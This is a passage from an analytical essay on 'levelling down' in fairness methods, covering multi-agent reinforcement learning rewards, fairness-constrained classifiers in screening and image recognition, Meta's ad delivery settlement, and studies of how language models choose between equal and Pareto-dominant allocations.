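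Zimmer and colleagues prove that training on such functions gets only to within a margin of the best score. The margin grows with errors in estimating each user's return, errors in estimating how much better an action was than usual, and errors that arise because each agent's estimates ignore its effect on the others. They concede that one can't reasonably neglect this last error when agents depend on each other, as they normally do in a shared world. The proof also assumes that returns are a concave function of the policy's parameters. For neural networks, it guarantees at most a local optimum. This fits the Job Scheduling results, where training on the same functions left the worst-off agent with almost nothing once agents could communicate only with neighbours.

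The generalised Gini function penalises levelling down, but its weights may make the penalty too small for agents to learn from. During training, the program multiplies each agent's estimated gain or loss from an action by that agent's weight. With ten agents and weights that halve from each agent to the next, the worst-off agent's weight is 512 times the best-off agent's. An action that greatly harms the best-off agent and helps nobody therefore lowers the score only slightly, and noise in the other nine estimates could easily hide the drop.

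One remedy is to teach agents to be productive first. Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two networks. One learns only to collect the agent's own reward, and the other receives the first network's recommendation and learns to serve the group. When they trained a single network on the two goals in turn, it lost its ability to collect rewards as training shifted to the group goal.

Better algorithms won't close the gap entirely. Fan and colleagues prove that if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected product in every environment, even among deterministic ones.

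A designer can also choose a suitable function but apply it at every step instead of to the final totals. Suppose two agents can take turns, each earning 3 on its own turn and nothing on the other's, or they can work side by side and earn 1 each on both turns. Taking turns gives final totals of (3, 3), and working side by side gives (2, 2). Adding the square roots of these totals gives 3.46 for taking turns and 2.83 for working side by side. Taking square roots at every step and adding those gives 3.46 for taking turns and 4 for working side by side, which trains both agents to choose the option that earns them less. Multiplying the agents' rewards at every step works even worse. In Job Scheduling, at most one agent earns anything at a given step, so the product is always zero and the agents have nothing to learn from.

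Fan and colleagues avoid this by storing what each user has received so far and adding the estimated future rewards before they apply the function. They apply it to each episode separately, so, as in Parfit's Case Two, the preferred policy can give every user a lower expected reward. For example, a policy that always gives (0.4, 0.4) is preferred to one that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, although each user expects 0.5 under the second, because the product of the second policy's rewards is zero in every episode. Fan and colleagues accept this because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Zimmer and colleagues apply their functions to expected returns, which reverses the choice.

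### Metro lines and shared resources

More recent work has moved from toy games towards public services. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) train an agent to draw a transport line across a map of Xi'an (841 cells) or Amsterdam (1,645 cells). They sort neighbourhoods by house price into two to ten groups, and the agent's reward for each group is the share of that group's travel demand that the line satisfies.

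One approach compares running totals that start from the worst-off group, rather than picking a welfare function in advance. For (10, 4) these totals are 4 and 14, for (4, 4) they are 4 and 8, and for (7, 7) they are 7 and 14. An outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high throughout and higher somewhere. So (7, 7) beats (10, 4), which beats (4, 4), and anything that Pareto-dominates an outcome also Lorenz-dominates it. The agent learns a set of undominated lines from which the city chooses.

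One of the training shortcuts may favour levelling down, even though the rule itself doesn't. The program can store only a limited number of past attempts, and in one version it keeps those closest to an ideal point, which is the highest total of any attempt divided equally between the groups. If (10, 4) has the highest total, the ideal point is (7, 7). On a common scale, (10, 4) is 4.2 away from that point and (7, 4) is only 3 away. Leaving aside a separate penalty for attempts that are too alike, the program would therefore discard (10, 4) before (7, 4), even though (7, 4) is worse for one group and better for neither. This matters only until the agent finds a better balanced line, which it usually hasn't done early in training.

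Michailidis and colleagues trained their agent and two leading alternatives, Pareto Conditioned Networks and GPI-LS, for up to 30,000 steps each. They report that their agent did better, especially with many groups. One of their three measures is the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, which penalises levelling down for any number of groups. None of the three gives the best-served group's level separately, so the scores alone don't show how much that group lost.

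In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), a central program allocates resources such as ride requests or places in homelessness services. It maximises (1 − β) times the total plus β times a fairness measure, which the designer can set to negative variance, α-fairness or the generalised Gini function. The framework needs no extra training because it adjusts value estimates that the agents have already learned. Kumar and Yeoh report that it outperformed strong baselines in ridesharing, homelessness prevention and a job allocation task.

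The choice of measure matters more here than the framework suggests. Suppose two agents are at (10, 4) and one more unit arrives that only the first can use. Giving the first agent the unit raises the total by 1 and the variance by 3.25, so with β above about 0.24 the program scores higher by throwing the unit away, as the children did with the spare eraser. With α-fairness or the generalised Gini function, it would hand the unit over at any β. Kumar and Yeoh also add a term that discourages well-off agents from taking what worse-off agents could use, which is reasonable as long as a worse-off agent can use it.

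### The missing button

None of these experiments has an equivalent of the button in Take apples. An agent can do less or get in another's way, but it can't wipe out what another has earned. The experiments therefore test whether agents hold back wastefully, and give only indirect evidence about whether agents would destroy what others have earned.

Running the same objectives in Take apples would take little compute, and the formulas lead to clear predictions. With twenty apples in one room and ten in the other, pressing the button halfway turns (20, 10) into (10, 10). The generalised Gini function falls from 10 to 7.5 and the product from 200 to 100, so a player trained on either should learn not to press the button. The Fair-Efficient Network's reward rises from about 35 to 100 for both players, so the poorer player should learn to press it. If nobody pressed it, the richer player should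 learn to leave half its apples on the ground.

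## Classifiers made fair by getting worse

A classifier is a program that sorts people or images into categories. It can always level down by making more mistakes, whereas an agent can level down only if its environment gives it a way to do harm, such as the button in Take apples.

Many classifiers work better for some groups of people than for others. The usual remedy, group fairness, requires some rate, such as accuracy, to be equal or nearly equal across groups defined by sex, race or a similar attribute. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) describes this as an optimisation problem, in which the classifier is trained to achieve the highest predictive performance that satisfies the fairness constraint. The constraint might limit the difference in accuracy between groups without specifying which group's accuracy has to change.

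### The cheapest way to close a gap

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness measures therefore lead to levelling down. One of its examples is cancer screening, and invented numbers show how it happens.

Suppose a program gives each patient a risk score and refers everyone above a threshold for a scan. Two groups each contain 100 people with cancer and 900 without. Each group has its own threshold, set to minimise the program's mistakes. The program finds 90 of the cancers in the first group but only 60 in the second, perhaps because the training data contained few patients from the second group.

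The hospital now requires equal detection rates. Lowering the second group's threshold finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans. Finding the first 10 extra cancers adds 15 false alarms, the next 10 adds 50, and the last 10 adds 120. Raising the first group's threshold misses more cancers but sends fewer healthy people for scans. Missing 10 more cancers avoids 8 false alarms, missing another 10 avoids 5, and missing 10 more after that avoids 3.

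| Detection rate in both groups | Change in missed cancers | Change in false alarms | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −30 | +185 | 155 |
| 80% | −10 | +57 | 47 |
| 70% | +10 | +2 | 12 |
| 60% | +30 | −16 | 14 |

A training algorithm that counts all mistakes equally will choose a detection rate of 70 percent for both groups. The program then finds 10 more cancers in the second group and 20 fewer in the first. The first group's loss doesn't help the second, because each group has its own threshold. Leaving the first group at 90 percent and raising the second to 70 would add 5 mistakes instead of 12. If a group's level is its detection rate, then lowering the first group from 90 to 70 while the second stays at 70 is levelling down.

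The case is slightly less clear for individuals, because 13 healthy people in the first group avoid a needless scan while 20 others have a cancer that nobody finds, but few people would think that a good exchange. Part of the problem is that the algorithm treats all mistakes alike. If the hospital counted a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm, 90 percent would be the best of the four options.

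The usual way of reporting results hides this. Accuracy across the 2,000 patients drops by 0.6 percentage points and the gap in detection drops from 30 points to zero, which looks like a large gain in fairness for a small loss in accuracy. A reader would need each group's detection rate to see that the program now finds 10 fewer cancers in total.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness* website describes a similar process in a bail system that wrongly rates too many Black defendants as likely to reoffend. The designer can first change the least certain of these ratings from high risk to low risk. At some point this causes more mistakes than the designer will accept. The designer can then close the rest of the gap between the groups only by changing the least certain low-risk ratings of white defendants to high risk. Some of those white defendants will wait for trial in jail as a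 result, and no Black defendant is better off.

### How a classifier differs from an agent that does harm

The envious player in Take apples acts on another player during the game, and it has to press the button at least once before it can learn that pressing increases its reward. When a classifier harms people, it does so by making worse predictions about them. Its training algorithm can usually calculate how each small change to the classifier affects the score, without first stumbling on a harmful action.

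Transfers are also harder. The AI Economist's planner could move coins from rich agents to poor ones, but a hospital can't take a correct diagnosis from one patient and give it to another. When groups compete for something limited, such as a fixed number of scans or the capacity of a small model, one group's loss can make another's gain possible. Otherwise, once the worse-served group has improved as far as it can, only levelling down will close the rest of the gap.

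The defence that fines in Harvest deter bad behaviour doesn't apply to the screening example, because patients can't reduce the gap by behaving better. But levelling down is easier to catch in a classifier than in an agent. An engineer can measure every group's rates on new data before the hospital uses the program, whereas an agent's harmful behaviour may appear only in situations that nobody tested.

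### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers had to recognise 13 attributes, including eyeglasses, grey hair and smiling. The two groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The table shows the change in percentage points when each method was added to the same kind of network. The true positive rate is the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier correctly identifies, just as the detection rate is the share of cancers found.

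| Method | Accuracy, best-served group | Accuracy, worst-served group | True positive rate, higher group | True positive rate, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the examples | −0.3 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +2.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Domain-independent training | −0.6 | −0.6 | +3.3 | +9.0 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | −12.7 | −16.4 |
| Adding synthetic images | −0.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 |
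| Penalty on the gap | 0.0 | −2.3 | −17.8 | −9.0 |
| FairMixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | −33.0 | −28.7 |
| g-SMOTE (the new remedy) | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| g-SMOTE, aimed at the worst-served group | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. FairMixup reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.0 to 3.6 points, but only because, in both groups, the classifier missed about 30 more of every 100 people with an attribute. This resembles Parfit's harsher case, in which Ben loses his remaining sight along with Anna.

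Zietlow and colleagues summarise the pattern as a loss for every group, with the largest loss for the groups that did best. But in their own figures, five of the seven methods reduced accuracy more for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, which widened the gap. Domain-independent training raised the true positive rate in both groups, and a hospital looking for tumours might prefer the resulting classifier to the original. However, a classifier can always raise that rate by predicting yes more often, and one that always predicts yes scores 100 percent, so Zietlow and colleagues judge methods mainly by the accuracy of the worst-served group.

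They explain that a large network can learn its training images almost perfectly. A classifier that makes no mistakes has no gap between groups, so a fairness penalty has almost no gap to correct during training. The gap appears on new images because the network generalises better for one group than for the other, and a penalty calculated on the training images doesn't reflect that difference. These methods still shrink the gap on new images. Random guessing gives every group the same true positive rate, so anything that makes a network worse in general can bring the groups' rates closer together.

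Smaller models, by contrast, make many mistakes even on their training data, so a fairness constraint can shift mistakes from one group to another, and the worse-off group may gain from the better-off group's loss.

Zietlow and colleagues' remedy, g-SMOTE, gives the network more varied examples. It takes a photograph and several similar ones that share an attribute, and uses an image generator to produce new faces that lie between them. One version repeatedly checks which group the classifier is least accurate for on images held back from training, and makes new faces for that group. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, while the gap in true positive rates, the usual fairness measure, grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points. A designer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the one approach that made the classifier more accurate for the group it served worst.

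The gain was larger with four groups, divided by sex and by whether people had the attribute. With the full training set, the targeted version raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 percent while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent, a lossy redistribution that a prioritarian could accept.

These results come from one set of photographs and from networks designed in the mid-2010s. They are good evidence about the methods of that time, but we can't infer from them how much a current image model would lose. The explanation should still apply to any network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

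### Why equal risk helps no group

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove that requiring equal risk across groups can't help any group if the designer could have chosen the minimax Pareto-fair classifier instead. A group's risk is the classifier's average loss on the group's members, so lower is better. Among the classifiers where no group's risk can be lowered without raising another's, the minimax Pareto-fair classifier has the lowest risk for whichever group does worst.

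No group does better under an equal-risk classifier than under the minimax classifier. Suppose an equal-risk classifier has a risk of 0.25 for every group. The minimax classifier has the lowest worst-group risk available, so its worst-served group has a risk of at most 0.25, and its other groups do at least as well as that one.

If a regulator insists on a gap of zero anyway, Martinez and colleagues recommend training the minimax classifier first and then degrading its predictions for the better-served groups until every group has the same risk. This is at least as good for every group as training for equal risk directly. It also makes the levelling down a separate step that somebody has to choose openly.

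Minimax is maximin applied to risk. Maximin allows levelling down, so Martinez and colleagues also require that no other classifier dominates the chosen one. Some gaps will remain because the available information predicts outcomes better for some groups than for others, so even the best possible model for each group would leave them with different risks. To reduce that difference without doing harm, the designer needs better data.

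They tested this on clinical notes from intensive care, using a program that predicted which patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient in fact died.

| Classifier | Accuracy over all patients | Average over the eight groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Trained on equal numbers from each group | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
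| Minimax Pareto-fair | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Minimax, then adjusted to equalise accuracy | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The last two rows are close to a direct measurement of levelling down. The adjustment narrowed the largest gap between groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points and lowered the average group's score by 6 points, but the worst-served group did not improve. The same adjustment did help when Martinez and colleagues applied it to an earlier fairness method, where it raised the worst group from 32 to 51.5 percent, so equalising can be worthwhile when the starting point is poor.

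The minimax classifier makes about 133 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the ordinary one, which performed very badly for patients who later died. This isn't levelling down, since the worst-served group gains more than 50 points. But the minimax rule sets no limit on how much accuracy other groups can lose for a small gain to the worst-served group, which is Crisp's complaint about absolute priority.

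On Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to predict who has a high income, the ordinary classifier was right for 92.3 percent of women and 80.5 percent of men. The minimax classifier changed these figures only to 92.1 and 81.3. No method was right for more than 81.5 percent of men, so equal accuracy would have required misclassifying roughly one more woman in ten.

### Advertisements, loans and newer theory

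Recent work has found the same problem in a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice, in which Meta agreed to change how it shows housing ads. Meta's system now adjusts an advertiser's bids so that an ad appears more often to groups that see it too rarely, or less often to groups that see it too much. The settlement scores each ad by its "variance", which is roughly the share of the ad's showings that would have to move between groups to match the audience it could have reached.

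Suppose men and women should each get half of an ad's showings, but women get 6,000 and men 4,000. The settlement's measure is then 0.1. Showing the ad to women 2,000 fewer times reduces the measure to zero, although men see the ad no more often than before. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement's terms allow this. The terms also count showings instead of people, so Meta could comply by showing the ad repeatedly to the same men.

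Imana and colleagues then ran pairs of identical real-world ads, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the measured variance, but ads reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so Meta's system was Pareto-dominated on reach in these tests. The fall in total reach is weaker evidence of levelling down in the strict sense, because reach may not have fallen in every group.

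*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two fairness objectives for a decision-maker who accepts or rejects applicants from two groups. Putting more weight on fairness never lowers either group's acceptance rate if the objective concerns only the worse-off group, but it can lower the advantaged group's rate if the objective concerns the gap between the groups. The decision-maker may also lose in the second case, because some of the people now rejected would have been worth accepting.

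Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to a classifier. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), people decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as repaying a loan, and complying costs some of them more than others. The model looks for rewards that are the same for both groups and also lead both groups to comply equally often. Whether this lifts people up or levels them down depends on the costs:

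- In one example, the first group's costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second group's average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If people comply whenever the reward exceeds their cost, a reward of 2 gets 84 percent of both groups to comply. Without any reward, the figures would be 50 and 16 percent.
- In another, the second group's costs average −1, so most of its members would comply for nothing. The only common reward that equalises the groups is now −2, a penalty for complying. Compliance drops to 16 percent in both groups, from 50 and 84 percent with no reward.

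The fairness requirement is the same in both examples. A regulator who wrote it into law without studying the groups involved wouldn't know which result to expect.

### Levelling up with a minimum rate

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal rates. They call this levelling up and test it on the Adult records. They train the classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping every group's rate at or above the minimum. This is a sufficiency rule for groups, with accuracy determining the rates above the minimum.

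In the screening example, a floor of 70 percent raises the second group to 70 and leaves the first at 90. This adds 5 mistakes, compared with 12 under equality, because it doesn't miss more cancers in the first group to close the gap. Higher floors add more mistakes. A floor of 80 percent finds 20 more cancers than the original program but sends 65 more healthy people for scans, and a floor of 90 percent finds 30 more cancers but sends 185 more healthy people. All of these extra scans go to healthy members of the second group, which the floor is supposed to help.

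Somebody therefore has to decide how many needless scans are acceptable for each cancer found, and the data can't settle that. Requiring equality is politically easier because nobody has to defend a number. A hospital that wants to avoid expense could choose a floor of 60 percent, which the program already meets, and leave the 30-point gap unchanged. A floor on detection alone is also easy to meet by scanning every patient, so it needs a limit on false alarms.

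Another option, suggested in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to combine equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. As written, the condition is that no group may be better off than its baseline, but "better" must be a slip for "worse", since only a ban on making groups worse off prevents levelling down. Such a ban also prevents many changes that aren't levelling down. If the baseline is (90, 60), it rules out (85, 85), where the first group loses 5 points and the second gains 25. The ban would suit people who object to taking anything from the better-served group, but a prioritarian would find it much too strict.

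### When levelling down might be justified

Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider arguments for levelling down that are close to O'Neill's reasons for valuing equality. People in a well-served group might refuse an advantage out of solidarity with those who can't have it. Ending an unequal service might remove a stigma from the group it served badly. And if the better-served group has to put up with a bad service too, it has a reason to press for a better one.

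They conclude that fair machine learning doesn't currently do the measurement, reporting or analysis that such a justification would need. This seems right, and the screening example suggests why the conditions are hard to meet. Solidarity requires people to know what they are giving up and agree to it, but the 20 patients in the first group whose cancers the program no longer finds don't know that anyone changed a threshold.

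Levelling down can also add to the stigma. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. The closure made access equal by removing it for everyone, but it can hardly have made Black residents feel more respected.

The argument about pressure for reform is the most practical of the three, but it depends on the better-served group noticing its loss. After the thresholds change, the hospital can publish equal detection rates for both groups, so patients in either group have less reason to complain.

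The argument works better if the hospital openly withholds a new program from everyone until it performs equally well for all. Vandersluis and Savulescu object that such delays would cause many avoidable deaths in the groups that medical algorithms already serve well. They argue instead for selective deployment, which means introducing an algorithm first for the groups in which it is reliable, and use breast cancer and melanoma as examples. They add that including groups with too little training data can harm those groups too.

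Selective deployment avoids levelling down, but it doesn't narrow the gap and may remove much of the pressure to close it. A hospital that preferred to wait for a program that works for everyone would need at least a rough estimate of how much sooner waiting would bring one, to weigh against the deaths in the meantime. Quietly raising a threshold also leads to deaths, and it puts no pressure on anyone to build a better program.

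## What language models choose when equality costs someone a good

The classifiers levelled down because their designers trained them with a limit on the gap between groups. Researchers usually have no such rule to inspect when a language model divides goods between people, so they have to infer from its answers how much weight it gives to equality.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 questionnaire. In each problem, two or three people want the same few goods but value them differently, and the task is to find the fairest allocation. The goods can't be split, but the prompt allows throwing one away. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

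### An equal split with a good left over

A small problem that Hosseini and Khanna added themselves shows what equality can cost. Two people value three goods as follows:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Apart from giving nobody anything, the only exactly equal allocation gives C to the first person and A to the second and throws B away, for levels of (35, 35). Giving B to the second person instead would raise that person to 75 without affecting the first, so throwing it away is levelling down in the strict sense. Giving A to the first person and B and C to the second would produce (45, 65), which is better for both than (35, 35).

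The total, the lowest level and the sum of square roots are all higher at (45, 65), and (35, 35) does no better on any threshold for having enough. The equal split doesn't prevent envy either, because the first person would rather have A than C. Only a strong dislike of the gap itself favours the equal split. If the score is the total minus a weight times the gap, (35, 35) beats (45, 40), which is also possible, only when the weight is above 3, and the limit for two parties is 1.

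### Composing an allocation and picking one from a menu

When the models had to propose an allocation themselves, they rarely proposed a perfectly equal one. Hosseini and Khanna report that 32.6 percent of Herreiner and Puppe's respondents proposed (45, 45, 45) in problem 6. GPT-4o proposed it in one of 100 responses, and the other models never did. Across all ten problems, people proposed the allocation with the smallest gap about 31 percent of the time, and the models did so between 6.5 and 8.5 percent of the time.

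Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models menus of four or five ready-made allocations and asked which was fairest. Gemini and Llama picked the equal option in fewer than 2 percent of responses, but GPT-4o and Claude now picked it most of the time. The table shows how often they did, and which option on the same menu, if any, dominated the equal one.

| Problem | Equal option | Option that dominates it | GPT-4o, from the menu | Claude, from the menu | People, composing |
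|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, three goods | (35, 35) | (45, 65) | over 60% | over 70% | not asked |
| 2 | (45, 45, 45) | (47, 45, 52) | over 60% | over 70% | 26.2% |
| 5 | (45, 45, 45) | (52, 48, 51) | over 80% | over 80% | 9.3% |
| 6 | (45, 45, 45) | (48, 60, 52) | over 80% | over 80% | 32.6% |
| 7 | (45, 45, 45) | none | over 60% | 70% or less | 55.1% |

Four of the five equal options are Pareto-dominated, although only (35, 35) involves throwing anything away. In problems 2, 5 and 6, the equal allocation distributes every good but gives some to people who value them less.

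The choices in problem 5 are the hardest to defend. That menu also contained (47, 46, 47), which has a gap of only 1 between the best-off and worst-off. Picking (45, 45, 45) instead left each of the three people 1 or 2 units worse off to close that gap. Half of Herreiner and Puppe's respondents proposed (52, 48, 51) for this problem. But they came up with their own allocations without seeing the menu, so the models' 80 percent and the people's 9.3 percent aren't directly comparable.

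The models probably didn't propose equal allocations because they couldn't find them. In their explanations, they describe handing out goods one at a time to whoever values each most, which tends to produce a high total but seldom equality. Hosseini and Khanna also explicitly told the models to find an allocation in which everyone values their own share equally. GPT-4o succeeded in 16 percent of responses to the two-person problem and 3 percent of responses to problem 5, while Claude succeeded in 12 percent and 0 percent. The models' failure to propose equal allocations is therefore weak evidence about their preferences.

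A worked example helped the models compose the equal allocation, but only in some problems. After seeing one, GPT-4o composed it for problem 2 in 28 percent of responses and Claude in 44 percent. For problem 6, the figures were 3 percent and zero. In problem 2, no allocation gives the worst-off person more than 45, so that person loses nothing under equality. In problem 6, the worst-off person could have had 48, which is more than the equal allocation gives. This difference is only weak evidence that the models gave priority to the worst-off, because both picked the equal option in problem 6 when it was on a menu.

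The wording of the question matters too. Moderate egalitarians can call (35, 35) the fairest allocation and still think (45, 65) is better overall, so a model that picks (35, 35) as the fairest might not choose it all things considered. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for an allocation, in the problems without money, every model most often produced the one with the highest total. They didn't test these wordings with a menu of allocations, so it's unclear whether the models' aims had changed or equal allocations were just hard to find.

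### Binning a good worth very little

In Herreiner and Puppe's problem 1, two people each get a good worth almost 50 to them, and a third good is worth 5 to either. About 70 percent of respondents threw the third good away, leaving (49, 48), and 23 percent gave it to the second person, for (49, 53). The majority's choice is close to the children's choice about the spare eraser. Hosseini and Khanna report that all four models also discarded the small good. They connect this with envy, because if the second person received it, the first would prefer the second's two goods to their own one. Claude may have discarded it for a simpler reason, since it tended to give each person one favourite good and leave the rest unallocated.

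Another menu comes closer to a pure test. Hosseini and Khanna made it from problem 2 by leaving out every allocation with a small gap. The table shows the percentage of responses for each option.

| Option | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 25) | 89 | 73 | 4 | 0 |
| (48, 45, 25) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (47, 48, 20) | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| (52, 48, 20) | 0 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
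| (92, 45, 20) | 0 | 14 | 73 | 93 |

The top two options differ only in whether the first person gets one good (48, 45, 25) or it is thrown away (45, 45, 25). Throwing it away benefits nobody, yet GPT-4o preferred that option by 89 to 11 and Claude by 73 to 3. Priority can't explain this, since any prioritarian score is higher when the first person has 48. Giving the good to the third person, to whom it was worth 20, would have brought all three to 45, but the menu didn't include that allocation.

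Hosseini and Khanna's result calls for caution for two reasons. They print the top option's levels as (45, 45, 45), which must be a slip, because they give its gap as 20. If the prompt repeated the slip, the option would have looked perfectly equal. They also list the options in order of increasing gap, so a tendency to pick the first option would produce much the same result.

Choices from a similar menu for problem 7 suggest the opposite. The menu included (30, 40, 45) and (30, 40, 50), so the third person could get 5 more without the others getting less. GPT-4o chose (30, 40, 45) once and (30, 40, 50) 46 times, while Claude never chose the first and chose the second 23 times. Both models most often chose (35, 35, 45), which has the smallest gap on the menu and also gives the worst-off person the most.

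No fixed weight on the gap between best-off and worst-off produces both results. Preferring (45, 45, 25) to (48, 45, 25) requires a weight above 1, and preferring (30, 40, 50) to (30, 40, 45) requires a weight below 1. GPT-4o and Claude may instead have picked the option with the smallest gap when they could identify it, without weighing gaps against losses.

### Envy weights and paid punishment

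Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small and now old model, play the ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10 and fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to its choices. They estimate an envy weight of 0.454 and a guilt weight of 0.542, whereas people usually give more weight to envy than to guilt.

The envy estimate of 0.454 looks too high. Corazzini and colleagues report that the model accepted practically any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 leaves a responder 8 behind, so under the formula its envy weight can be at most 1/8. With a weight of 0.454, the model should have rejected offers of both 1 and 2. The difference matters a lot for levelling down, because an agent with a weight of 0.454 would give up 1 unit to destroy anything over 3.2 units of a richer party's payoff, while an agent with a weight of 1/8 would do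 so only if it destroyed more than 9 units.

The guilt estimate comes from the model's offers as proposer, which were close to half. A proposer may offer half because it expects the other player to reject a smaller offer, so a generous offer isn't clear evidence of guilt. Taken at face value, a guilt weight of 0.542 describes an agent that shares what it has but doesn't destroy any of it.

*Outraged AI* (2025) let models pay to punish unfair splits. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times those of people, and GPT-3.5's were about 35 times. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, stayed high up to 20:10, and depended less on the price.

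This resembles the results from the menus, where GPT-4o and Claude favored exact equality even when the alternative was almost equal. But the target has behaved unfairly, as with rejected offers in the ultimatum game, so this isn't pure levelling down. A cleaner test would let models destroy money that its owner got by luck, as people could in the money-burning experiments.

### Models from 2026

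The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The team tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which were all small enough to run on its own machines. Each model answered fifteen sets of questions about dividing money or helping the environment, and played three games for tokens against a partner that followed a fixed, disclosed rule.

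Abels and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gives to payoffs, the environment and the gap between the two players. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the gap a weight close to zero in both the questions and the games. They weighted the partner's payoff roughly as much as their own in the questions, but in the games they gave weight almost entirely to their own.

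Neither pattern gives a model a reason to level down. A model that values both payoffs equally loses by destroying the partner's tokens, and one that values only its own payoff is indifferent to the partner's loss and won't give up any of that payoff to cause it.

The games did allow destruction. In one of them, two players choose how much effort, from 0 to 10, to put into harvesting a shared resource, and each unit of effort reduces the return on everybody's effort. Take a single round with settings from the range in the paper, in which the partner puts in 10 and the environment isn't at stake:

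| Model's effort | Model's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | −14 | −14 |

A selfish player puts in 1. Putting in 2 instead lowers the model's payoff by 0.3 and the partner's by 3, and the only benefit is that the two payoffs become equal. An envy weight of just over 0.11 would make this worthwhile. A player that cared only about the gap would be indifferent between −14 each and 10 each.

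The near-zero estimates are therefore some evidence that these models don't give up some of their own payoff to level down. The evidence is indirect because each estimate pools choices from hundreds of scenarios, many of which don't offer that option. The method also uses the same weight whether a model is behind or ahead. A model with a preference against being behind and a preference for being ahead could therefore get a weight near zero, even though both preferences would give it a reason to harm the other player.

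In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models reliably rejected options that were strictly worse than others. But nobody else's payoff was involved, so choosing a worse option couldn't make anything more equal. The result makes it less likely that current models pick dominated allocations just because they fail to notice that a better one is available.

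Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it, and that adding a third, clearly worse option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Menus of allocations come in some order and usually include dominated options, so small differences in how often each allocation was picked mean little.

Different prompts could account for the whole difference between GPT-4o's answers and those of newer models. Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest allocation, while Abels and colleagues gave no instruction about what to value. The results therefore don't establish that newer models favor equality less than GPT-4o does.

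### From answers to objectives

Language models' answers depend heavily on the request, whereas a reward function ranks outcomes the same way however somebody asks about them. When Abels and colleagues told the same three models to care only about equality, the average weight on the gap in the games rose from about zero to 0.98. It fell to −0.99 when they told the models to favour inequality instead. Hosseini and Khanna found that requiring a fixed answer format from the start changed Claude's most common allocation in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three.

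A weight estimated from prompts thus depends on both the model and the instruction it was given, and needn't correspond to anything in the model's training objective. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that models pick up social habits from human writing. A model could learn in this way that people call equal shares fair, without being rewarded for small gaps between shares. A weight of zero on a questionnaire also doesn't guarantee how a model will act, because the models in the 2026 study were much more selfish in games than their questionnaire answers predicted.

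Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in Take apples by setting the envy weight themselves. Researchers could do the same with a language model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several preset attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. A weight on equality might be harder to install, but the same procedure would let an experimenter set it on either side of the limit and see whether the model starts to destroy things.

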